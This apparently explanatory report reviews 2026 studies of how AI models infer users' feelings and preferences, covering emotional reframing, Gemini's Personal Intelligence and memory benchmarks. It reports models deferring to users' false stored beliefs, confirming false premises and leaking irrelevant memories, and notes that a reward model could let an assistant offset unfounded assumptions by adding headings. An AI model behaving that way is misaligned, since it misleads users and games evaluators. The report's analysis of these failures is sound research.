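A model can also misrepresent feelings that a person has just described to it at length. In *Rewriting the Self* (October 2026), Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues asked 28 people to write about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, rewrote each account using cognitive reframing, a therapeutic technique that replaces harsh thoughts with more balanced ones. The model looked for distorted thinking, challenged it, proposed a more constructive view and connected this view with the person's values and goals. Participants saw only the final version, which was still in the first person, as if they had written it themselves.

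| Measure | Average change | Participants who changed in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings (1–5) | −0.61 | 61% |
| Emotional intensity (1–10) | −1.39 | 75% |
| Text fits the person they want to be (1–5) | +0.61 | 54% |
| Text fits who they are now (1–5) | −1.29 | 68% |
| Text feels like their own (1–5) | −1.93 | 79% |

The improvement in mood is hard to interpret because there was no control group and participants gave their first ratings just after writing about something stressful. Some of them might have felt better a few minutes later anyway. The fall in ownership is unsurprising because a machine had rewritten the text.

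The interviews are more informative. One participant, whose visa status kept him from visiting his family, read in the generated text that he could find ways to stay connected and supported, and called this "empty talk". Another wanted to convey worry that lasted until the very last moment, but the model gave the story a happy ending. A third objected to a first-person sentence about committing to embrace their identity and values, because they didn't feel confident saying anything so definite. The method makes such mistakes more likely because it requires the model to bring in the writer's values even when the account of a bad week doesn't mention them.

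The participant who refused the commitment also warmly praised the model for using "often" where "I don't" would have been too absolute, a choice they found "emotionally accurate". But they felt that the model was putting words in their mouth, and would have accepted suggestions from another voice "as long as it doesn't pretend to be me". Other participants liked that the model wrote in the first person. One man, who had felt judged by mental health professionals, said it was like hearing his own thoughts.

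A woman who had written about a past relationship said the model "gave me the word 'beneficial'". She had not thought about the relationship that way before, and found this helpful. It may have been an insight, or she may have adopted the model's description much as people in the skin-sensor experiment adopted the label on their signal. We can't tell which from the study, and she may not be able to tell either.

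Yang and colleagues recruited almost entirely graduate students, none of whom reported a current mental health diagnosis or treatment. Someone with depression might have a greater need for the more hopeful version, or might find it harder to bear. One participant said all the positivity made "my dark side seem even darker".

### An argument that the last word belongs to the person

If a model and a user disagree about what the user feels, someone's account has to count. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, argues that it should be the user's, a principle called "affective sovereignty". An earlier paper by R. S. Kim had defended the principle on ethical grounds, such as autonomy and dignity. Inoshita tries to derive it from the limits of measurement, in five steps:

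1. Researchers can define the meaning of an emotional expression as the spread of labels that people would give it if asked under fixed conditions.
2. For some expressions, people would still disagree however many of them a researcher asked.
3. A realistic number of labels is too small to establish the spread for a single message, and a model's confidence in one label doesn't show that it has done so.
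4. If a system can't in principle recover a quantity, nobody should treat its output as the authoritative value.
5. The person who has the emotion knows most about its context, and a wrong label from outside can distort how they understand themselves. The final say should therefore rest with them.

Inoshita's example for the third step is a text that two people label "confused", two "disappointed" and one "neutral". One of the paper's measures of disagreement is the chance that two randomly chosen people would give different labels. Calculated directly from the five votes, it is:

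1 − (0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.64

As Inoshita points out, small samples make this figure too low on average. With n people it averages (1 − 1/n) of the true value, or 80% with five. Dividing by 0.8 corrects this and gives 0.80. The corrected figure is still noisy, though. If the "neutral" voter had chosen "confused", it would have been 0.60.

Five votes are clearly too few to measure the spread of readers' answers, but a thousand would measure it well enough. The spread can therefore be recovered in principle, though the fourth step requires that it can't. No number of votes can turn a real split into a single label, so the argument does count against a model that outputs "You are confused" with 95% confidence, but not against one that predicts readers would be divided between confusion and disappointment.

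A more serious problem is that the labels come from people other than the writer. Suppose someone writes "Great, another Monday" and all 100 readers take it as annoyance, but she loves her job and meant it. There is no disagreement to measure, and Inoshita accepts that a system may have some limited authority in such cases, but only the writer knows what she meant. Readers can also be split over a message whose author has no doubt about what it meant.

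The argument therefore depends mostly on the fifth step, which doesn't rely on the statistics. Inoshita compares emotion-reading AI to a scale marked in grams, which can't measure a difference of half a gram. But that doesn't mean the person holding the parcel can feel the difference. To justify giving users the final say, one has to show that they know something the system doesn't, such as what happened that day or what they meant by a remark. They usually do, which is a good argument for Inoshita's practical proposal that companies should tell people which emotion a system has attributed to them and let them correct or reject it.

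### People can be wrong about their own feelings

People can misread their own feelings, as when a man insists for months that he is only tired while his wife can see that he is depressed. Machines can also mislead people about their feelings, as the random mood meter did.

Inoshita replies that users' authority is procedural. It comes from their role in piecing together and interpreting their circumstances and taking responsibility for the result, and doesn't require infallible access to a true emotion. This reply works for many everyday purposes. An assistant that has saved "User is anxious about work" should delete it when the user objects, even if the user might be mistaken, because a wrong deletion usually does little harm and the user is the one affected if the label stays.

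Other people don't have to believe the user. The tired man can decide what goes into his assistant's memory, but his wife can still have her own opinion, and he may be glad of it later. An assistant can also raise a concern by sticking to what he has told it, for example, "You've mentioned skipping meals three times this week. Is something going on?" This lets him dispute the interpretation without first having to deny a diagnosis.

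Inoshita goes further and wants the person's own interpretation to be the final reference point when a system intervenes because of an inferred emotion. That is sensible for a car that changes the music because the driver seems frustrated, but too strict when a user describes a plan to kill himself and adds that he feels fine. An assistant should respond to the plan, which it can do without claiming to know his feelings better than he does.

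### False alarms and missed distress

Many people in distress don't say so, so an assistant that never guesses will miss some of them. Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, asked 200 American adults about four kinds of help from a chatbot or robot. Participants were most willing to seek out an agent that would alert them if an elderly parent fell. A hospital system that monitors patients' emotions and alerts the care team to distress came third. A home assistant that notices when someone is overwhelmed with work and suggests a break came last, and this is close to what GPT-5.2 Instant was doing.

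In every scenario, participants rated their gladness that the service existed for others higher than their own willingness to use it, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some may have felt no need for it. The ratings also leave out most of the harm from false alarms, because Mathur and colleagues told participants to assume the system performed at least as well as an average human.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 out of 10,000 messages come from people in hidden distress. A model recognises 80 of them and misses 20, but it also wrongly flags 495 (5%) of the other 9,900 messages.

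| Policy | People reassured for no reason | Distressed people missed |
|---|---|---|
| Reassure everyone | 9,900 | 0 |
| Reassure only those flagged | 495 | 20 |
| Reassure nobody | 0 | 100 |

If missing one distressed person is as bad as M false alarms, the total harm, measured in false alarms, is 9,900 for reassuring everyone, 495 + 20M for reassuring only flagged users, and 100M for reassuring no one. Reassuring only flagged users is best when M is between about 6 and 470, and reassuring everyone is best above that. A company might easily put M above 470, since a patronising sentence irritates most users only for a moment and a missed crisis can end in a death. GPT-5.2 Instant's habit of reassuring users is therefore less foolish than it looks when someone has only burnt some toast.

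But the calculation assumes that reassurance works. If "you're not broken" helps only one distressed person in ten, withholding it does a tenth as much harm as the calculation assumes, and reassuring everyone becomes the best policy only when M is above about 4,700. False alarms can also cause misses. Someone who has been told to take a breath in reply to a question about a dishwasher may skip the same words when they need them, or may have stopped using the assistant by then.

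The table also treats every response as equally annoying, but a short question bothers people much less than a speech about self-compassion, so weaker evidence can justify asking one. An explicit mention of suicide calls for a direct response, even at the risk of offending someone who was joking. For a question about dating in San Francisco, "What keeps happening?" would be enough. It gives an unhappy user a chance to say more and takes everyone else a few seconds. GPT-5.2 Instant's answer included this question in its closing lines, but it began by telling the user they weren't broken.

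## Assistants that draw conclusions from mail, photos and past chats

ChatGPT inferred distress from one typed sentence. Google's assistant, Gemini, can search years of a person's mail and photos before it answers, but it can still draw wrong conclusions about that person.

On 14 January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search history. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), the Google vice president in charge of the Gemini app, describes waiting in line at a tyre shop without knowing the tyre size for his minivan. Gemini suggested all-weather tyres as one option because it had found photos of family road trips to Oklahoma, and it read the van's number plate from a picture. The number plate is an observation, which Woodward could have checked against the van itself. The tyre suggestion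 is a modest inference about how the family will drive in future.

### One receipt, several ways to misread it

Google also published a list of mistakes to expect. Most of the examples below are from *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), and the one about golf photos is from Woodward's announcement. Neither document reports how often these mistakes occur.

| What Gemini finds | What it may do | What went wrong |
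|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of photos of the user at a golf course | Assume the user loves golf | Motive: the user goes for their son's sake |
| A receipt for concert tickets | Suggest heavy metal concerts nearby | Person: the tickets were a present for a brother |
| An order for the first book in a series | Recommend the second book | Completed act: the user returned the first one the next day |
| Signs of a marriage | Suggest an anniversary dinner | Date: the couple has divorced |
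| Signs that the user loves coffee shops | Plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops | Relevance: the user does love them, but asked about Australia |

The mistake about the book is the easiest to fix, because the return probably left an email in the same inbox that a more thorough search would find. A divorce may leave no single message that settles the matter, so an assistant might do better to rely on old facts about relationships only when something recent supports them. It should also be more careful about relationships than about books, because suggesting an anniversary dinner with a former husband could spoil someone's evening, while recommending an unwanted sequel wastes a few seconds.

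More golf photos would not help the assistant work out whether the user likes golf. Suppose that 70% of people with hundreds of photos at golf courses like golf and 30% go along for someone else. Another hundred photos would barely change those odds, because both groups keep taking them. One email about the son's next tournament would be much better evidence of which group the user belongs to.

The coffee-shop itinerary has a different kind of fault. Gemini's inference about the user's taste is correct and would probably pass most of the checks for epistemic overreach in the audit of unusual days. The error is in how Gemini interpreted the request, so more evidence about the user would not fix it. Venkatachary calls this "tunnel vision", and it is the clearest case of over-personalization.

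Some cases fall in between. If a user with a marathon coming up asks what socks to buy, Gemini may recommend only running socks. The marathon is real and could be relevant, but the user may need socks for a wedding.

### What Google's limits can catch

Connecting apps to Gemini is optional and off by default, and users choose which apps it can read. Their permission doesn't strengthen the evidence for what Gemini infers, however. For example, a receipt can be weak evidence of someone's taste in music even if they agreed to share it.

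Gemini also tries to show which connected information it used, so that users can verify an answer. The user would quickly spot the mistake about the brother's tickets, because they remember buying them. In the golf example, the photos shown as the source would be genuine, and the user would have to supply the motive.

Users can correct Gemini in the chat ("I don't like golf"), ask for an answer again without personalization, or open a temporary chat that doesn't use personal data. Participants in the study of ChatGPT inferences wanted to be able to correct what a system had concluded about them, but Venkatachary admits that Gemini sometimes misses corrections, for example by recommending a steakhouse a week after a user says "I don't usually eat steak." Venkatachary attributes such lapses mostly to ambiguous wording, and "usually" does allow for exceptions. They may also happen because a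 correction leaves the original records in place. If Gemini searches the inbox again and finds six steakhouse bookings, it may recommend a steakhouse again.

The last limit is that Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions" about sensitive subjects such as health, but will discuss them if the user asks. This is a sensible default for a pharmacy receipt, which could be for anyone in the household. But a user recovering from surgery might welcome a holiday plan that took it into account. The rule also depends on the topic and who raises it, not on the strength of the evidence. Geoffrey Fowler asked ChatGPT to grade his heart, so a rule against unprompted assumptions would not have prevented the F it gave him.

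### What users have said since

MacRumors reported that Google later opened the feature to free users in the United States and extended it to Search's AI Mode and the Chrome browser. Published reactions are mixed, and all are individual accounts.

A writer for 9to5Google (2026) was pleased with Gemini's music recommendations a week after the launch. He had been telling Gemini which songs he had on repeat, so the recommendations were based on preferences he had stated himself. A contributor to Android Authority was also happy to have Gemini search old email threads for him, but saw a crucial difference between that and Personal Intelligence. With both the music and the email threads, the user had decided what was relevant.

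The writer of Tom's Guide's *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week* had the opposite experience. When she asked for a chicken recipe, Gemini brought up the book she was promoting and an upcoming book fair, and recommended recipes that would save her time. She reports that this sort of thing happened nearly every time. Her work account, which didn't have the feature, gave cleaner answers, so she switched it off. She had no complaint about privacy and didn't say that Gemini had its facts wrong. (She paraphrases the answers, with some exaggeration for effect, so they are better evidence of her irritation than of Gemini's exact words.)

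A review republished in Techyes' *Gemini personal intelligence ai* reports that Gemini had become reliable at finding personal information but still got other details wrong. An assistant can know which restaurants a person likes and still send them to one that has closed, and the reviewer remarked that one trip to a vacant storefront is enough to put someone off.

In July, Woodward asked people on X what Gemini still couldn't do well, and got more than 1,700 replies. The top complaint was that Gemini's connections to Gmail, Docs and other Google apps weren't reliable enough, according to The News International's *Google admits biggest Gemini app problems, promises major fixes* (2026). The complaints the article describes don't include over-personalization, but this is weak evidence that it had become rare, because people who are asked what Gemini can't do well tend to name missing abilities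 rather than unwanted ones.

### A cook who asks about HTTPS

Several research groups have built tests of whether assistants know when to leave personal information out. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 questions for 20 people, based on long-running conversations from an existing research collection. One of them often talks about cooking, food blogs and kitchen tools. The test question is how HTTP differs from HTTPS, and a good answer doesn't mention any of these interests. Other questions test whether answers on related topics become repetitive, and whether the assistant gives in to the user on facts or in moral disputes.

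Hu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each without memory and with four memory systems. Memory lowered overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. On questions unrelated to the person's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.94 out of 100 without memory, 77.61 with the simplest memory system and 37.97 with the worst.

The comparison favors the models without memory, which could not mention a user's cooking because they had no access to that information. But it does show that neither the memory systems nor the models limited the use of irrelevant memories. The memory systems retrieved entries even when nothing stored was relevant to the question, and the models then gave those entries more than twice as much weight per word as the question.

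OP-Bench includes 200 questions that presuppose something false about the user's past, such as a class they never took. The assistant should say that it has no record of this. Access to real memories made both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash more likely to confirm the false premise. GPT-4o-mini scored 68.45 on these questions without memory and between 22.20 and 26.80 with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 26.40 to between 14.00 and 17.10.

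### Rhythmic music at bedtime

A stored preference can also match the topic of a request but not apply to it. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. An assistant that matches "music" with "audio" will recommend dance music.

RPEval, the test by Feng and colleagues, gives a model a request and one or more stored preferences. For each preference, the model has to choose between ignoring it, offering suggestions based on it alongside general ones ("support"), and basing the whole answer on it ("dominate"). In the coffee-shop itinerary, a preference dominated when it should at most have supported.

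| Correct choice | People | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 86% | 6% | 38% | 28% | 12% |
| Support | 100% | 84% | 78% | 34% | 58% |
| Dominate | 98% | 24% | 82% | 96% | 82% |

The models were bad at judging whether each preference applied, even though the researchers had reminded them to consider it. When there were several preferences to judge, people got all of them right 73% of the time, while the models did so between 2% and 6% of the time.

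The human scores are a demanding benchmark because the annotators were mainly in-house researchers with years of experience with dialogue assistants. Other people might disagree more about when a taste in music is relevant. Four models are too few to establish Feng and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, but Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest of the four, did worst.

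### Facts that leak and beliefs that stick

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 500 pairs of a question and a list of stored memories. In 200 of these pairs, the list includes memories from one part of the user's life that aren't needed to answer a question about another. The models failed most often (61%) when the question was about health and the list included memories of the user's education. To give an invented example, a model might mention the user's poor chemistry marks in an answer about painkillers.

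Another 200 combinations pair a user's belief with a question that needs an objective answer. The assistant fails if it changes its answer to fit the belief. The remaining 100 test whether the assistant uses a memory when it should, since a model could otherwise get a perfect score by ignoring all memories.

| Model | Leaked an irrelevant memory | Deferred to a stored belief | Failed to use a helpful memory |
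|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

Claude Opus 4.5 used nearly all the helpful memories and leaked fairly few of the others, so an assistant can limit leaks without losing useful recall. Gemini 3 Pro was about as good at recall but leaked more than three times as often. That higher leak rate is consistent with the complaint about the chicken recipe, although the researchers tested the model with their own instructions rather than through the Personal Intelligence feature.

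These rates are a poor guide to how often leaks happen in ordinary use, because the researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that reliably made models fail. People then checked that the combinations were realistic. When the researchers swapped the memories between questions at random, leaks became 2 to 12 times rarer.

The scoring also raises the figures. A model answered each of these questions three times and failed if even one answer was bad. If every question had the same chance p of a bad answer, the failure rate would be:

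1 − (1 − p)³

If each of the three answers to a question leaks independently, a failure rate of 53% means that about 22% of answers leak. If some questions always produce a leak and the rest never do, 53% of answers leak. The typical model therefore leaked in between 22% and 53% of its answers. Counting the worst of three makes sense for a company with millions of users, since somebody will get the bad answer, but a single user would see leaks less often than the table's failure rates.

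### Reasoning backwards from the request

Feng and colleagues also propose a method, RP-Reasoner, for deciding when a preference applies. It starts from the idea that people choose their words to suit what they want. Someone who wanted a strong beat at bedtime would probably have mentioned it, so its absence from the request is a clue. In symbols:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

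The first term on the right is the chance that a user with this intent would have worded the request this way. The second is how plausible the intent is for this user before the assistant has seen the request. With invented numbers, the bedtime example might look like this:

| What the user may want | Chance of this wording | Plausibility for this user | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
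| Something calm | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 56% |
| Some of each | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 24% |
| Something with a strong rhythm | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 20% |

The user's taste counts in favour of rhythm, but the wording outweighs it.

Language models can't directly estimate how likely a particular wording is, so for each possible intent, RP-Reasoner has the model generate the user's ideal phrasing of the request and compare it with what they typed. It ranks the intents by how closely the two match and again by plausibility, then picks the intent with the lowest sum of ranks.

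Ranks are easier for a model to produce, but they don't show how strong each clue is. In the example, the three intents rank 1, 2 and 3 on wording and 3, 2 and 1 on plausibility, so each intent's ranks add up to 4. The method breaks ties at random, so the user would get dance music one time in three, although the probabilities clearly favour something calm.

Even so, RP-Reasoner did better than the alternatives. On RPEval questions with several preferences, it handled every preference correctly in 24.0% of cases, compared with 1.3% for an ordinary prompt and 6.7% for a prompt to reason step by step. Feng and colleagues also tried it on failures collected from a commercial assistant and report that it resolved about 80% of them. By the strict standard of getting every preference right, RP-Reasoner succeeded in 73.4% of these cases and an ordinary prompt in 48.2%, so about half of the failures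 were resolved without a special method. A prompt that reminded the model to judge whether each memory applied succeeded in only 12.6%.

### Hiding memories or sorting them

A simpler approach is to keep irrelevant memories away from the model. Pulipaka and colleagues had a program compare each memory with the question and pass on only those with similar meaning. With the strictest setting, average leakage fell from 50% to zero. However, the models then failed to properly use helpful memories in 97% of cases, up from 20%, so they did hardly better than with no memory. Similarity in meaning is a poor guide to usefulness, because a memory such as "I'm allergic to nuts" can matter to a question it doesn't much resemble, such as "What should I bring to the picnic?"

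Assistants commonly receive memories as one long list. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues kept all the memories and changed only their layout, grouping them by domain. They had a language model sort the list under eleven standard headings, such as health, finance, employment and romantic life, and add new headings where those didn't fit.

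On PersistBench, the sorted list reduced leakage in all seven models tested. Average leakage fell by 8.8 percentage points from 56.2%, a reduction of roughly a sixth. In DeepSeek V3.2, for example, it fell from 69.0% to 55.0%. Failures to use a helpful memory also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%, so the improvement didn't come from ignoring memories. A more elaborate version with subheadings reduced leakage by only 4.2 points.

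That is a good result for just rearranging a list, but most of the leakage remains. The method works best when a memory clearly belongs to one domain, and many memories span several. A divorce, for example, is a romantic, legal, financial and housing matter. The test lists also had at most 16 memories, while a long-time user may have hundreds. Deference to stored beliefs barely changed (from 96.5% to about 95%). This is unsurprising, because a false belief about investing is still under the right heading when someone asks about investing.

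Sorting would not fix the inference from the golf photos either. The assistant would file "loves golf" under hobbies and could use it the next time the user asked what to do at the weekend.

### What 87 people preferred

In OP-Bench, RPEval and PersistBench, nobody judged answers about their own life. Language models did most of the scoring, and human annotators checked the questions or the scores for invented users. Pulipaka and colleagues had six annotators compare eight of the models, and the annotators' ranking agreed closely with the automatic one. But an annotator can't know whether a particular user minds the assistant mentioning their book.

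*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) is the exception. Participants extracted a profile and recent questions from their own ChatGPT accounts and added events from the past month. For each question, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with access to nine of the person's memories and another without. The participant then chose between them without being told which was which. Removing careless responses left 821 judgments from 87 people.

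| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memory only if it clearly helps | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memory where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memory whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Overall, memory gave no advantage, and pushing the models to use it made things worse. The effect varied considerably by model. With the middle instruction, participants preferred Claude's and GPT's answers with memory, but they chose Gemini's answers without memory almost twice as often as those with it (59.5% against 30.7%).

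One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over a few evenings. Without memory, the assistant asked what "them" referred to. With memory, it assumed three films, apparently because a memory mentioned a Spider-Man trilogy, and the participant slightly preferred that answer. Another participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. With memory, the assistant proposed noon because the profile described that as the person's most productive time. The participant much preferred the answer that left this out. Neither participant gave a reason, and it would be hard to write a rule about memory that predicted both choices.

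The researchers therefore tried to learn the rule from the judgments. They built a reward model, a program that scores answers so that developers can train an assistant to produce higher-scoring ones. It compares the two answers on 12 features and adds up the differences, each with its own weight:

score = 0.646 × headings + 0.571 × length + 0.386 × relevance of the memories + 0.323 × proportionate assumptions − 0.201 × unwarranted assumptions + smaller terms

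Each feature is measured in standard deviations, and a higher score means the participant is more likely to have preferred the answer with memory. On the 291 pairs where participants had a strong preference, the model predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data with 72.8% accuracy. Always picking the answer without memory would have been right 55.0% of the time, and asking GPT-5.2 to judge was right 58.1% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose the answer with memory in 67.2% of pairs, compared with 45.0% for participants. A company that relies on such a judge to improve its assistant would be training it to use memory more often than these participants preferred.

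Accuracy much above 72.8% may not be possible. Ten participants repeated some of their judgments after three days, and where they had first expressed a strong preference, they chose the same answer 73.9% of the time. (With only 46 such comparisons, the true figure could be anywhere from about 60% to 84%.)

Because of these weights, an assistant trained on the score could learn to make up for unfounded assumptions about the user by adding headings. An answer that is one standard deviation worse on both kinds of assumption loses 0.524 points, while one standard deviation more headings adds 0.646. The researchers present the score as a way of predicting preferences, and nobody has yet trained an assistant on it, so developers could still remove the features for headings and length first. That would make the score somewhat less accurate, since the three memory features alone predict only 62.5%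 of choices.

The study may also understate how much people dislike unsupported conclusions. Participants saw only 15 of their roughly 100 questions, and the researchers favoured pairs with large differences that the person's memories supported. This selection probably removed answers with baseless claims.

### When the memory itself is wrong

Most of these tests ask whether an assistant uses a fact about the user in the right place, and take the fact for granted.

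| Test | What it can reveal about unsupported conclusions | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|
| OP-Bench | Whether the assistant confirms a false memory (200 of 1,700 questions) | A language model |
| RPEval | Very little, since its main results use preferences given as facts | Researchers set the correct choices; a language model scored written answers |
| PersistBench | Whether the assistant endorses a user's belief, or applies a fact about the user to someone else | A language model, with a check by six annotators |
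| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Whether users prefer answers that assume less about them | 87 users, about their own questions |

An assistant could get full marks on the first three and still make a bad recommendation because its memory is wrong. Suppose the memory contains "User enjoys heavy metal", but it is the user's brother who enjoys it. When the user asks about concerts this weekend, the entry is relevant, belongs to the right domain and ought to influence the answer, but it is false. Nothing in the entry marks it as an inference, a distinction that Monteiro and colleagues want interfaces to preserve.

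One precaution is to require more evidence before saving a conclusion. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did this to build realistic users for a test of assistants that work across social media, chats and calendars. The researchers started from more than a million records of people liking, sharing, watching or skipping posts. A language model proposed up to three possible preferences for each clear signal, deliberately guessing too much, and the researchers then discarded guesses that other records didn't support. An explicit action, such as a like, counted as 1 point, and an implicit one, such as watching to the end, counted as half a point. A lasting preference needed 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, which is 100 actions. A short-term interest, such as an upcoming trip, needed 3 points. One skipped post never counted as dislike, since the person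 might have been busy.

This is much stricter than saving "User is vegan" after one request for a recipe. But nobody can ask the people concerned whether the surviving preferences are right, because, to protect privacy, each artificial user in the source data combines the histories of about ten people with similar interests. The hundreds of golf photos would also pass easily.

Saving the record and leaving the conclusion open would be safer. "Bought two tickets for a metal concert in May" stays true whoever went, and needs no correction when an email to the brother turns up. If the user later asks what's on this weekend, the assistant can mention the tickets and ask whether they were for the user.
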